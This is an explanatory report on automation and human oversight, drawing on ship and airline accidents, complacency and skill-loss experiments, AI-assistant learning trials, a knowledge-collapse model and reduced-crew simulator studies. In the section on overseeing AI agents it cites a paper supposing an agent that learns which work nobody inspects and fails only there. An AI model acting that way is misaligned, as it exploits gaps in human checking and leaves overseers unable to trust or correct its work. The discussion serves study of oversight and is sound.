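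The aircraft was too high. While trying to lose height, Lee chose an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. On the 777 this combination put the automatic throttle into a state called hold, in which it stayed switched on but no longer adjusted the engines to maintain the speed. The pilots' displays correctly showed the word HOLD, but as with the letters DR on the ship, the crew had to know what it implied.

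The speed fell well below the target of 137 knots. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013* gives it as 106 knots when the aircraft hit the seawall. Lift varies with the square of speed, so at the same angle to the air the wings would have produced only about 60 percent as much lift:

(106 ÷ 137)² ≈ 0.60

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) records that three of the 291 passengers died. The probable causes it lists include that the crew unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, did not monitor airspeed adequately, and delayed abandoning the landing after they knew they were too low and slow.

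An MD-80 crew sets its speed markers by hand and then compares the needle with them. Asiana 214's displays also showed both the target speed and the actual speed. The cockpit forgot its speed in the sense that no person or machine was using the difference to control the engines. Lee expected the automatic throttle to do this, but its logic left the task to him.

The four tests give different results here than they did for the ship. Output was correct across the Pacific and became wrong only in the last minutes. The third pilot in the cockpit called out that they were descending too fast, so the crew detected part of the problem, but nobody acted on the speed in time. A pilot called to abandon the landing and try again only 1.5 seconds before impact. The engines responded normally, but the Flight Safety Foundation quotes the NTSB's finding that by the time the crew realised they had to abandon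 the landing, the aircraft no longer had the performance to do it. On renewal, this was a training flight, meant to produce the next competent captain, and it showed how uncomfortable an experienced airline pilot could be with landing in clear weather when one electronic aid was missing.

### Air France 447: control handed back

The automation on Air France flight 447 detected that its own information was unreliable, which the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot could not do. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were in charge. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), drawing on the findings of the French investigators, the BEA, reports that at 2 hours 10 minutes the measured speeds became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected.

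An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes in which the oncoming air raises the pressure. The speed is roughly proportional to the square root of this extra pressure, so if ice blocks a tube and the extra pressure falls to a quarter, the displayed speed falls to about half. An A330 has three probes so that its computers can compare their readings, but all three were flying through the same ice crystals.

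When the autopilot disconnected, the A330's computers also switched to a backup mode called alternate law, which lacks the normal protection against pulling the nose up so far that the wings stall. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and everyone aboard died.

Under the procedure for this situation, the pilots should have set a nose angle and engine power that they knew would give a safe speed, a method that works without any airspeed reading. BEA's *Final Report* (2012) lists, among the events that led to the accident, the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with this procedure and their delay in identifying that the aircraft had left its flight path.

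The pilots had little time to work out what was happening, and their instruments made it harder. The probes were probably clear again within about a minute, but by then the pilots had reason to distrust the speed readings. A stall warning sounded repeatedly, but when the aircraft became extremely slow, the computers rejected the speed readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could then start it again. The captain came back after about a minute and a half, but he had missed the start, and no one in the cockpit said that the aircraft was stalled.

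The aircraft passed part of the detection test, because its computers detected the bad speeds at once. They did not show the pilots which information was still reliable, and the pilots then failed to detect the stall, which was a different error. Recovery failed completely. On renewal, the investigators pointed out that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had hours to find a small error that no alarm announced, whereas these pilots had several alarms and a few minutes. Better alarms would have been a good remedy on the ship but would have helped less here, because the crew also needed practice.

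### The accidents that did not happen

Christopher Hart, then acting chairman of the NTSB, said the crew of Asiana 214 had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand. He also said that "Automation has made aviation safer," as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014). Anyone who reads only these accident reports might miss that benefit and conclude that automation makes crews dangerous.

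Investigators study accidents, so they do not see most of the cases in which automation prevented one. Suppose that a fault or mistake endangers 100 flights in a million, and that crews who fly by hand recover from 90 of them. Automation cuts the number of dangerous events to 5, but the crews are now out of practice and recover from only 3:

by hand: 100 × 0.10 = 10 accidents per million flights

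automated: 5 × 0.40 = 2 accidents per million flights

As these invented numbers illustrate, automation can make crews four times as likely to fail in an emergency and still prevent 80 percent of accidents. Investigators would write reports on the two crashes, and both reports might describe confused pilots. They would probably write much less about the three recoveries, and nothing about the 95 emergencies that automation prevented.

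The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague calculated in 2024 that passengers worldwide faced about one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a fall of about 97 percent. Over the same decades, cockpits became much more automated and lost the flight engineer. The decline is strong evidence that flying with two pilots and many computers is safer than flying used to be, but it doesn't show as clearly how much automation contributed, since engines, weather radar, air traffic control and training improved too. Some of the most valuable equipment, such as the alarm that warns of nearby terrain, also has a machine monitoring the pilots rather than pilots monitoring a machine.

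Ships ran aground on these shoals before they had satellite receivers. At about 20:40 on the evening it grounded, the *Royal Majesty* passed close to where the *Argo Merchant* had grounded and broken up 19 years earlier, according to *Professional Mariner*. The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and its crew had coped with earlier losses of signal. Investigators recorded those losses only because the ship later ran aground.

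These objections limit what accident reports can show about how often automation fails, but not about how it fails. The loose cable, the ignored code and the plotting from a single source are well documented, and the same sequence could happen on another ship with the same equipment. A low accident rate doesn't show that crews are still good at recovering from failures, because a system that rarely fails rarely tests them. Martyn Thomas, a fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering, compares people to backup systems that "aren't being exercised". Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* quotes his advice to turn automated systems off sometimes.

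### Back to the stars

By the mid-2000s, the US Navy had largely stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, because satellite receivers were far easier to use and more accurate. Officers were concerned that an enemy could jam or disrupt GPS, so the Navy brought the training back for ships' navigators around 2011, and the US Naval Academy returned it to the curriculum in 2015.

Navigators use a sextant to measure a star's height above the horizon. For each degree the star is short of directly overhead, the ship is 60 nautical miles from the point on the earth beneath the star. A star 50 degrees above the horizon is 40 degrees short, so the ship is somewhere on a circle around that point with a radius of 2,400 nautical miles. Navigators find the point using an almanac and an accurate clock. A second star gives another circle that crosses the first near the ship, and a third star can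 reveal a mistake, as the third bearing does in harbour.

This method needs no signal that an enemy can jam. It is slow, though, and needs a clear view of the sky and horizon. A good sight is accurate to within a mile or two, which is poor compared with GPS but good enough to keep a ship off most shoals in the open sea.

No published study seems to have measured how well the newly trained officers can do it, how quickly they lose the skill, or whether their training would help a crew recover without GPS. The academy's course initially lasted only a few hours, so it probably taught officers the principle more than it made them fluent. A few trained people might still be enough to teach others, in which case the change would be more useful for restoring the skill over time than for handling an immediate emergency.

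Training in celestial navigation would help crews detect errors only if they took sights when nothing seemed wrong. By dawn on 10 June the *Royal Majesty* was probably about 8 miles off its track, and a competent star sight could have shown this if the sky was clear enough. But its officers had a working Loran-C receiver beside the GPS, and checking it would have revealed the same error with much less effort.

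## Experiments on what monitors notice, remember and learn

Accident reports can't show whether the crews of the *Royal Majesty* or Air France 447 would have coped better if they had done more of the work by hand. Experiments can compare manual and automated work, at least on a small scale. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits can make the human part of a job harder. Many of the experiments test this argument.

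Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly becomes a monitor. But skills fade without use. Bainbridge contrasts an experienced operator, who changes a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, with a novice, who overshoots and then overcorrects. After a long time monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. He also has to take over at a difficult moment, because the automation normally hands over only when something unusual has happened.

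A monitor who has to take over a plant needs knowledge as well as manual skill. People recall best what they use often, which Bainbridge illustrates by asking readers to think of a subject they passed at school and haven't thought about since. The monitor also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Some operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but a monitor who has to act at once doesn't have that time.

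Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators write a log so that they stay attentive, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Twelve years after her paper, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did much the same when they plotted the ship's position on their chart every hour.

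Her last worry is that later operators would lack the skills of the people who monitored automated plants in the early 1980s. Those people had once run plants by hand, and she reports a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills". She concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Much of this is reasoning from general psychology, with a few studies and anecdotes. Some thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Case studies have similar limits to accident reports.

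### Missing what the machine misses

The best-known experiment on noticing is in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people did a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in several tanks while the computer monitored a set of meters.

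Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) give the most detailed account of the procedure in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. They tested 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four meters drifted away from the middle. Usually the computer turned on a red light and fixed the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to see the drifting pointer and press a key. The experimenters told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

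| Group | People | Faults the computer missed, out of 16, in successive ten-minute blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2 ... |
| Constant, low reliability | 6 | 7, 7, 7, 7 ... |
| Variable reliability | 12 | 7, 2, 7, 2 ... or 2, 7, 2, 7 ... |

The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. By then, people in both the constant groups and the variable group had faced an average of 45 faults that the computer missed, but the groups differed in how predictable the computer was. The variable group was soon catching more than 80 percent of these faults, while the constant groups' detection rate stayed low. The gap was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes but was significant in every later block. Once the automation was off, the constant groups improved but did not catch up.

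Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the idea that people who repeatedly see a device in the same form make up their minds about it early and stop checking it. They were surprised that the constant groups did about equally badly whether the computer missed 2 faults or 7. With six people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have failed to find a real difference.

A better machine can hide the loss of attention. Suppose one computer catches 14 faults out of 16 and its inattentive monitor catches a third of the rest, while another catches only 9 and its alert monitor catches 80 percent of the rest (the monitors' rates are invented):

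good computer, inattentive person: 14 + (2 × ⅓) ≈ 14.7 out of 16

poor computer, alert person: 9 + (7 × 0.8) = 14.6 out of 16

Someone who counted only the faults that got fixed would rate the two pairs as equal. If both computers then stopped, the first person would catch about 5 of the next 16 faults and the second about 13.

The second experiment in the 1993 paper shows a limit on the effect. When people had nothing to do except watch the meters, they caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So when participants missed the drifting pointers, it was because they were attending to other tasks, not because they couldn't see them. This doesn't refute Bainbridge's claim about half an hour, because the meters went wrong every minute or so, and she was worried about a display on which nothing happens for days.

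Real equipment also fails much less often than the computer in these experiments, which missed at least one fault in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues did not test automation that was more than 99 percent reliable, but they suspected that complacency would cause trouble there too. That seems likely, because someone monitoring such a system would have even less reason to check it.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices, and reports that simple practice does not remove it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow a computer's wrong advice or fail to act because it gave none. Instructions and training did not prevent this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals. Adding a second monitor may therefore help less than expected, as on the *Royal Majesty*, where two officers in turn trusted the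 same receiver.

### Taking over

A monitor who notices a failure then has to do the job. In a 1995 experiment, two researchers automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from rules, and then let it fail. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. Those who had kept more control over the decisions while the program was working lost less awareness. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working something out to passively receiving it.

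Participants in a laboratory hardly have time to lose a skill, so this experiment mostly isolates the problem of not knowing what is going on. Giving the monitor part of the decision to make while everything is still working would solve that problem, but practising the task at weekends would not.

Short spells of automation seem to do little harm. In another of the 1992 experiments, 24 young adults did a set of tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for the next ten, then took it back, and repeated this four times. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting drop in performance when people returned to manual work. Automating one task also helped people do the others better, though the benefit shrank with practice. With only six people per group, the researchers could have missed a small drop. The result is compatible with Bainbridge's argument, which concerns months or years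 of monitoring. It also suggests that alternating between manual and automatic work is a reasonable way to limit the harm.

### What airline pilots had kept

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots to study the loss of skill over years of using automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each spent about five hours in a simulator beside a second pilot, who carried out routine requests but did not point out problems or offer advice.

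Casner and colleagues were following up a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained people to fly on instruments, stopped their flying for four months and then tested them again. The trainees had largely kept their ability to scan the instruments and move the controls, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations. The airline pilots in the later study had not stopped flying, but a computer had been doing much of their work.

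The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. As they descended towards the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases with the autopilot on and in 5 of 48 when flying by hand. The difference was not statistically significant. Only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised with all the aids switched off.

Oddly, after abandoning a landing and climbing away, pilots who steered by hand held their assigned speed better without the automatic throttle. They missed it by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 cases with the automatic throttle on, but in only 2 of 32 when they also controlled the engines themselves. Casner and colleagues had already suspected, from a similar pattern during the descent, that the automatic throttle or the pilots' understanding of it was a problem when the autopilot was off. The crash of Asiana 214 also involved manual steering with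 the automatic throttle on, so a half-automated cockpit may be harder to manage than a fully manual or fully automated one.

Navigation went much worse. The pilots had to find their way with radio beacons instead of the computer's map, a skill all 16 had learned in training but none still practised. They could still operate the equipment, and 15 of the 16 reached the beacon. The errors came when they had to work out where they were and what came next. Four did not set the final course printed on their chart, seven were off by about 2 nautical miles or more in judging where they should abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the errors that Casner and colleagues counted.

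For the last test, the experimenters secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Visibly checked other instruments | Strayed, or came close to a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

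Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, though they were in a simulator with researchers watching and may well have expected trouble. Five did not look at the altimeters that still worked, and all five strayed from their altitude. Seven of the eleven who did look also strayed.

The airspeed fault resembled the one on Air France 447. 14 of the 16 pilots responded to the first stall warning by lowering the nose, which the pilot flying the Air France plane had not done. But only 5 added engine power, and half set off the warning four or more times, one of them 13 times. The pilots recovered better than the Air France crew did, but slowly. Each had a competent colleague beside them who had been told not to help.

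Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 percent of the time when the flight management computer was navigating, and 5 percent of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind wandering accounts for roughly 30 percent of the variation in errors between pilots. With 16 pilots that estimate is very rough, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

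Casner and colleagues favour the view that pilots keep their skills if they use their free time to follow what the automation is doing, and lose them otherwise. They may be right, but the experiment can't establish it, because nobody tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft. A pilot who is easily distracted might always have navigated badly. The 1971 experiment did test the same people before and after, and found the same split between manual and cognitive skills, which makes skill loss the more likely explanation.

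Seven pilots said their airline at least sometimes had them practise with puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the other pilots on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had already warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies.

### Learning the work with an AI assistant

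All the pilots had learned to fly by hand before a computer took over. Bainbridge was concerned about later operators who never learned to work by hand, and recent trials with AI systems come closer to testing that concern.

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin on programmers learning an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. They recruited 52 people, mostly junior software engineers, who regularly used the programming language Python but did not know this library, which runs several operations at once. Everyone had to write two small features with it, but only half could use an AI assistant, which was able to write the solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

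The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people would need to supervise an AI programmer. The assistant's users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Among the programmers who used the assistant, scores varied widely with how they used it. Those who handed over the whole job tended to score below 40 percent, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about code it had written, tended to score 65 percent or more. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these ways of working, so the more curious programmers might have learned more anyway. The quiz came straight after the work, so we don't know how the two groups would have compared after a month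 on the job.

A larger trial, published by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in 2025, did vary the design of the assistant. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics, some classes with an ordinary chatbot, some with a chatbot tutor that teachers had helped to design and that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books. The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48 percent and the tutor by 127 percent. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the books-only group, and students who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group.

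The hints prevented most of the harm, and exam marks were not detectably better or worse, even though practice marks were much higher. A manager who saw only the practice sessions would have thought that both assistants were helping people learn.

Both trials studied beginners over short periods, using assistants that answer questions. An AI agent carries out a whole task in many steps, which leaves its user even less to do. People probably don't learn more from approving an agent's work than from asking an assistant for answers, but these trials didn't test this.

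### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Companies that sell AI agents usually expect a person to approve important steps and check the results. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that doing this job weakens the abilities it requires.

The experiments start from the problem that an agent produces plans, reasoning, tool commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Users must also supervise the agent while pursuing a goal of their own. As requests for approval pile up, they stop reading them closely and rely on shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan as a description of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also get less practice at the work itself, and beginners may never learn it.

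Mitchell and colleagues add that many AI systems, unlike Bainbridge's machines, are trained on human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next overseer less likely to look closely. The worst case is an agent that can predict which work nobody will inspect and fails only there.

The experiments support parts of this argument. People who were busy with other tasks missed failures of a predictable machine, and an agent's user is usually busy with other tasks. Pilots whose computers navigated for them struggled to keep track of their position. Programmers who had an assistant learned less. No experiment described here tests the feedback loop, since the meter-watching program from 1992 did not learn from its users. Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as a potential problem,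 and it deserves a direct test.

Their slogan is broader than the evidence. In the 1993 experiment, people whose only task was monitoring did it well, and the pilots who kept their minds on the flight made fewer errors. A more accurate claim is that inattentive oversight degrades the overseer, and that people with other work to do find it hard to stay attentive. Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence about AI consists of users' own reports and early studies, including one of brain activity in essay writers that gave rise to the phrase "cognitive debt".

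They propose six groups of remedies, and the older experiments bear on most of them.

| Remedy | Example | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Overseers record their own decision before seeing the agent's | Fits the 1995 result that people who keep making decisions stay more aware |
| Decision design | The agent asks for approval only where human judgement matters | Fits the finding that competing tasks cause missed failures |
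| Behavioural monitoring | Employers plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them | Mixed |
| Training and exercises | Overseers regularly do the work without AI | Good support for practice, weak support for instruction alone |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | Some support, since attention fades and short spells of automation did little harm |
| Role design | Overseers do not benefit from approving the output | Not tested |

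Planted errors resemble the variable automation that kept people alert in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, and they would show an employer directly whether anyone was still checking. But Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. An employer could reconcile the two positions by telling overseers that it plants errors and revealing each one straight after the review, so that they learn to doubt their own checking and not the agent. None of these experiments tested this. Mitchell and colleagues also concede that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that overseers may start working to satisfy the measure. For example, if an employer tracks how long reviewers spend on each approval, reviewers can leave the window open.

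Several of the remedies slow the agent down, and its owner was partly paying for speed. Bainbridge wrote that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. She also cited a study in which a computer aid made results worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well. For some tasks it may be sensible to have a second program do the checking and keep people for the few decisions they can properly assess.

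Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while they are happening. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the harder skill. Pilots had decades to adapt, yet in 2014 they were still good at steering and worse at working out where they were. This suggests that people adapt unevenly, mostly in the skills they are made to practise.

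### A model of knowledge collapse

So far the overseer has been one person, who can ask a colleague or read a manual. But other people had to learn what the manual says before they could write it. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use a mathematical model to study what happens to a community's shared knowledge when AI gives everyone good personal advice.

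In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, which anyone can use, and knowledge of one's own situation. Neither is much use without the other. An investor, for example, needs to understand both how shares and bonds work and how much risk she can bear.

People acquire both kinds through the same effort. The investor learns a little about markets while working out what to do with her own savings, and some of that reaches other people. A programmer who fixes a rare fault may post the solution on a public forum. Each contribution is tiny and mostly benefits others, so nobody considers it when deciding how much to learn. Taking bearings on the ships Hutchins studied was likewise both work and training.

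AI then supplies the personal part. The better its advice, the less people gain by learning for themselves, so they put in less effort and add less to the shared stock of general knowledge. That stock needs constant renewal because knowledge goes out of date, as when a new disease appears. As the stock shrinks, learning becomes less worthwhile, and people put in even less effort.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can tip over. The original model is more general, and lets people adjust their effort gradually. Here the stock of knowledge starts at 100 and loses a fifth of its value every year. If people learn, they add 20. They learn only if it is worth at least 30 to them, where

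value of learning = stock × (1 − AI accuracy)

Without AI, learning is worth 100, people keep learning, and the stock stays at 100 (80 + 20). With AI that is 50 percent accurate, learning is worth 50 and nothing changes, so people have good advice and a full stock of knowledge. Above 70 percent, learning is worth less than 30 and everybody stops. Suppose that accuracy is 80 percent for three years, and that a government then bans the AI for a year and afterwards limits its accuracy to 50 percent:

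| Year | Stock | AI accuracy | Value of learning | Do people learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80% | 20 | No |
| 1 | 80 | 80% | 16 | No |
| 2 | 64 | 80% | 13 | No |
| 3 | 51 | None (ban) | 51 | Yes |
| 4 | 61 | 50% | 30.5 | Yes |
| 5 | 69 | 50% | 34 | Yes |

If the government had skipped the ban and gone straight to the 50 percent limit in year 3, learning would have been worth about 26 and the stock would have kept falling. Without a ban, the stock would be about 26 by year 6, and people would then not start learning again even if the AI disappeared. The AI's personal advice would still be accurate, but nobody would have the general knowledge to use it.

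Acemoglu and colleagues derive the same kind of policy from their model. According to MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of their paper, the policy starts with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, then permanently caps AI accuracy. In the model, people are best off when AI is moderately accurate. A cap would be hard to defend in practice because it would deliberately give some people worse advice today, perhaps about an illness, to protect a stock of knowledge whose tipping point no one has measured.

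The collapse also depends on the AI's advice being accurate enough and on people sharply cutting back their learning in response. In the simplified version they stop all at once, which is the extreme case. MIT notes that in professions with compulsory training, AI would erode shared knowledge without eliminating it. Airline pilots are an example, because their employers and regulators decide how much they practise.

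The model treats AI advice as a substitute for learning. That seems about right for the programmers who handed over the whole job, but others asked the same assistant for explanations and apparently learned well. If many people used AI for explanations, better AI could increase effort. The model's basic version also assumes that only people produce general knowledge. If AI adds to that knowledge, collapse becomes less likely, though according to MIT, public knowledge would still shrink unless AI's contribution were very strong.

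There is little direct evidence for the model yet. MIT points to falling activity on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions, and calls this suggestive. A programmer who asks an AI privately leaves nothing for the next person to find. But fewer posts don't necessarily mean less knowledge, since the forum may have already answered many of the questions that people no longer post.

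One recommendation from the model, to improve how people pool what they learn, doesn't depend on finding the tipping point. In the model, better pooling through means such as forums, professional networks and open collections always makes people better off and makes collapse less likely. A ship operator or airline might circulate accounts of failures that crews caught in time, so that a new officer could learn from a loose cable that was noticed before the ship ran aground.

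## Trials and models of smaller crews and remote control

Airlines and shipping companies also shrink crews on purpose, usually to save money or because they expect a staff shortage. A machine, a colleague or somebody on the ground can take over what the removed person did. Sometimes nobody does, because nobody had noticed that the work was part of the job.

### From five people in the cockpit to two

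In the mid-twentieth century an airliner might carry five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. According to *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), a briefing from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute, the de Havilland Comet of 1952 had a crew of four, because one person both navigated and worked the radio. The Boeing 747-300 of 1983 had three, and the Airbus A350 of 2015 has two.

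| Person removed | Main work | What took it over |
|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Sending and receiving messages, often in Morse code | Voice radio, which the pilots use themselves |
| Navigator | Finding the position from stars, radio signals and dead reckoning | Radio beacons, then onboard navigation computers, with pilots entering and checking the route |
| Flight engineer | Watching and adjusting engines, fuel and electricity | Automatic controls and warning displays, with pilots working through the checklists |

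A flight engineer was also a third person who might notice a mistake, and no equipment directly replaced that role. American pilots' unions objected to two-person crews, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that adding a third person would not be justified on safety grounds. The accident record since then gives little reason to think the task force was wrong. Pilots have lost some of the navigator's skill, though, as some 747 pilots found in 2014 when they had to navigate without a computer's map.

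The second pilot is harder to remove. According to *Enhanced ground support*, which draws on simulations at a NASA research centre, crews have stayed at two mainly because each pilot makes up for the other's mistakes or sudden illness.

### Two pilots, one resting, or one alone

NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration tested what happens when the second pilot leaves and nothing replaces him. Thirty-six pilots from five airlines, all current on the Boeing 737-800, formed 18 crews. Over two days they flew from Denver to Albuquerque in a simulator, with a live controller on the radio and storms along the Rocky Mountains. Some failures happened with a normal crew of two, some while the first officer flew and the captain rested, unable to see or hear the cockpit, and some with one pilot entirely alone.

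Kramer, Etherington and colleagues describe one of the six failures in detail in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*. Each engine turns an electrical generator through a drive shaft, and the left shaft broke. A backup generator was already out of service, so the aircraft had one source of main power left. Many warning lights came on at once, and three of them pointed to different checklists. The important checklist was the one for disconnecting the broken drive, which could otherwise have damaged the generator further and perhaps started an engine fire.

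Six crews or single pilots faced this failure in each arrangement:

| | Two pilots | One resting | One alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with the right checklist | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Ran it at some point before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Lost cabin pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Landed safely | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Flying pilot's average safety rating (1 acceptable, 7 unacceptable) | 1.75 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

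The two-pilot crews found the right checklist at twice the rate of the others, but the numbers are very small. Eight of the 18 crews found it, and four of those had two pilots. If crew size made no difference, the two-pilot crews would still do at least this well about one time in five. The difference in safety ratings was statistically significant, but the ratings measure how pilots felt about the flight. One pilot flying alone was so busy that he ran no checklist.

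The loss of cabin pressure is more revealing, because some crews in every arrangement failed to manage it. With one generator left, the aircraft's computers shed electrical loads to protect it, which made the air-conditioning units trip off at unpredictable moments. Pilots had to keep resetting them, or the cabin slowly lost pressure. No display showed the link between the broken shaft and the air supply, so crews had to know it or work it out. None of the three single pilots who lost pressure put on an oxygen mask. Some pilots said that in a real aircraft they would have felt their ears popping and acted sooner.

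*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises NASA's report on all six failures. Every flight again landed safely. Two-pilot crews used checklists more consistently and kept closer to the intended flight path. Pilots made errors in all three arrangements, and made more when alone than when a colleague was resting. The second pilot also brought knowledge that would not appear in a task list, for example that Grand Junction in Colorado has a suitable airport that few airlines use.

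The cockpit in these trials had no new equipment to take over the second pilot's work, so the remaining pilot did it or nobody did. The trials are therefore good evidence against flying today's 737 with one pilot, but much weaker evidence about an aircraft designed for a single pilot.

### One pilot awake over the ocean

Long flights usually carry three or four pilots so that some can sleep while two fly. Manufacturers have proposed to EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, that these flights carry only two pilots, with each flying alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps.

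Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested a version of this with nine crews in an A350 simulator in Munich. On each flight, the captain left with a researcher for a briefing room or the coffee bar. In one flight, a passenger then became steadily more ill. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed in turn over the North Atlantic. The captain was back in his seat about two minutes after the first officer called for help, but he could not act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to simulate sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

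In 8 of the 18 flights, the first officer had already changed course for another airport on his own, and four of those crews later chose a different one. One first officer chose Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed the runway in one direction, so he would have had to land with a strong tailwind. He noticed his mistake while explaining his decision to the captain. A colleague therefore helps partly by being someone to explain things to. Rutten and colleagues suggest that a pilot alone could talk aloud, as programmers sometimes explain faulty code to a rubber duck.

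A first officer accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and a warning alerted him at once. Other problems persisted after the captain returned. Three crews left the engines' reverse thrust out of their landing calculations. They calculated that they needed such a long runway that they chose London, about an hour further on, although the display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not establish whether these crews had forgotten the reversers or were deliberately keeping them as a safety margin.

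The 15-minute rule gave first officers a difficult choice. One kept flying towards Iceland while he waited for his captain, which took him further from the British airports. In 11 of the 18 flights, the returning captain broke the rule and started helping. These captains had not slept, so the trial could not show whether their early help would have been good after two hours in bed. Several pilots said that the A350 had made the failures easy to handle, and that they would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

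Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, went through the flight one situation at a time and asked what would do the second pilot's work:

| What the second pilot does | Possible replacement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that the other pilot is ill | Sensors, or visits from cabin crew | No single instrument detects every kind of incapacity, and visits may be 15 minutes apart |
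| Checks decisions | Automatic checks | They cover only predictable tasks |
| Takes over | Waking the resting pilot | Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes |
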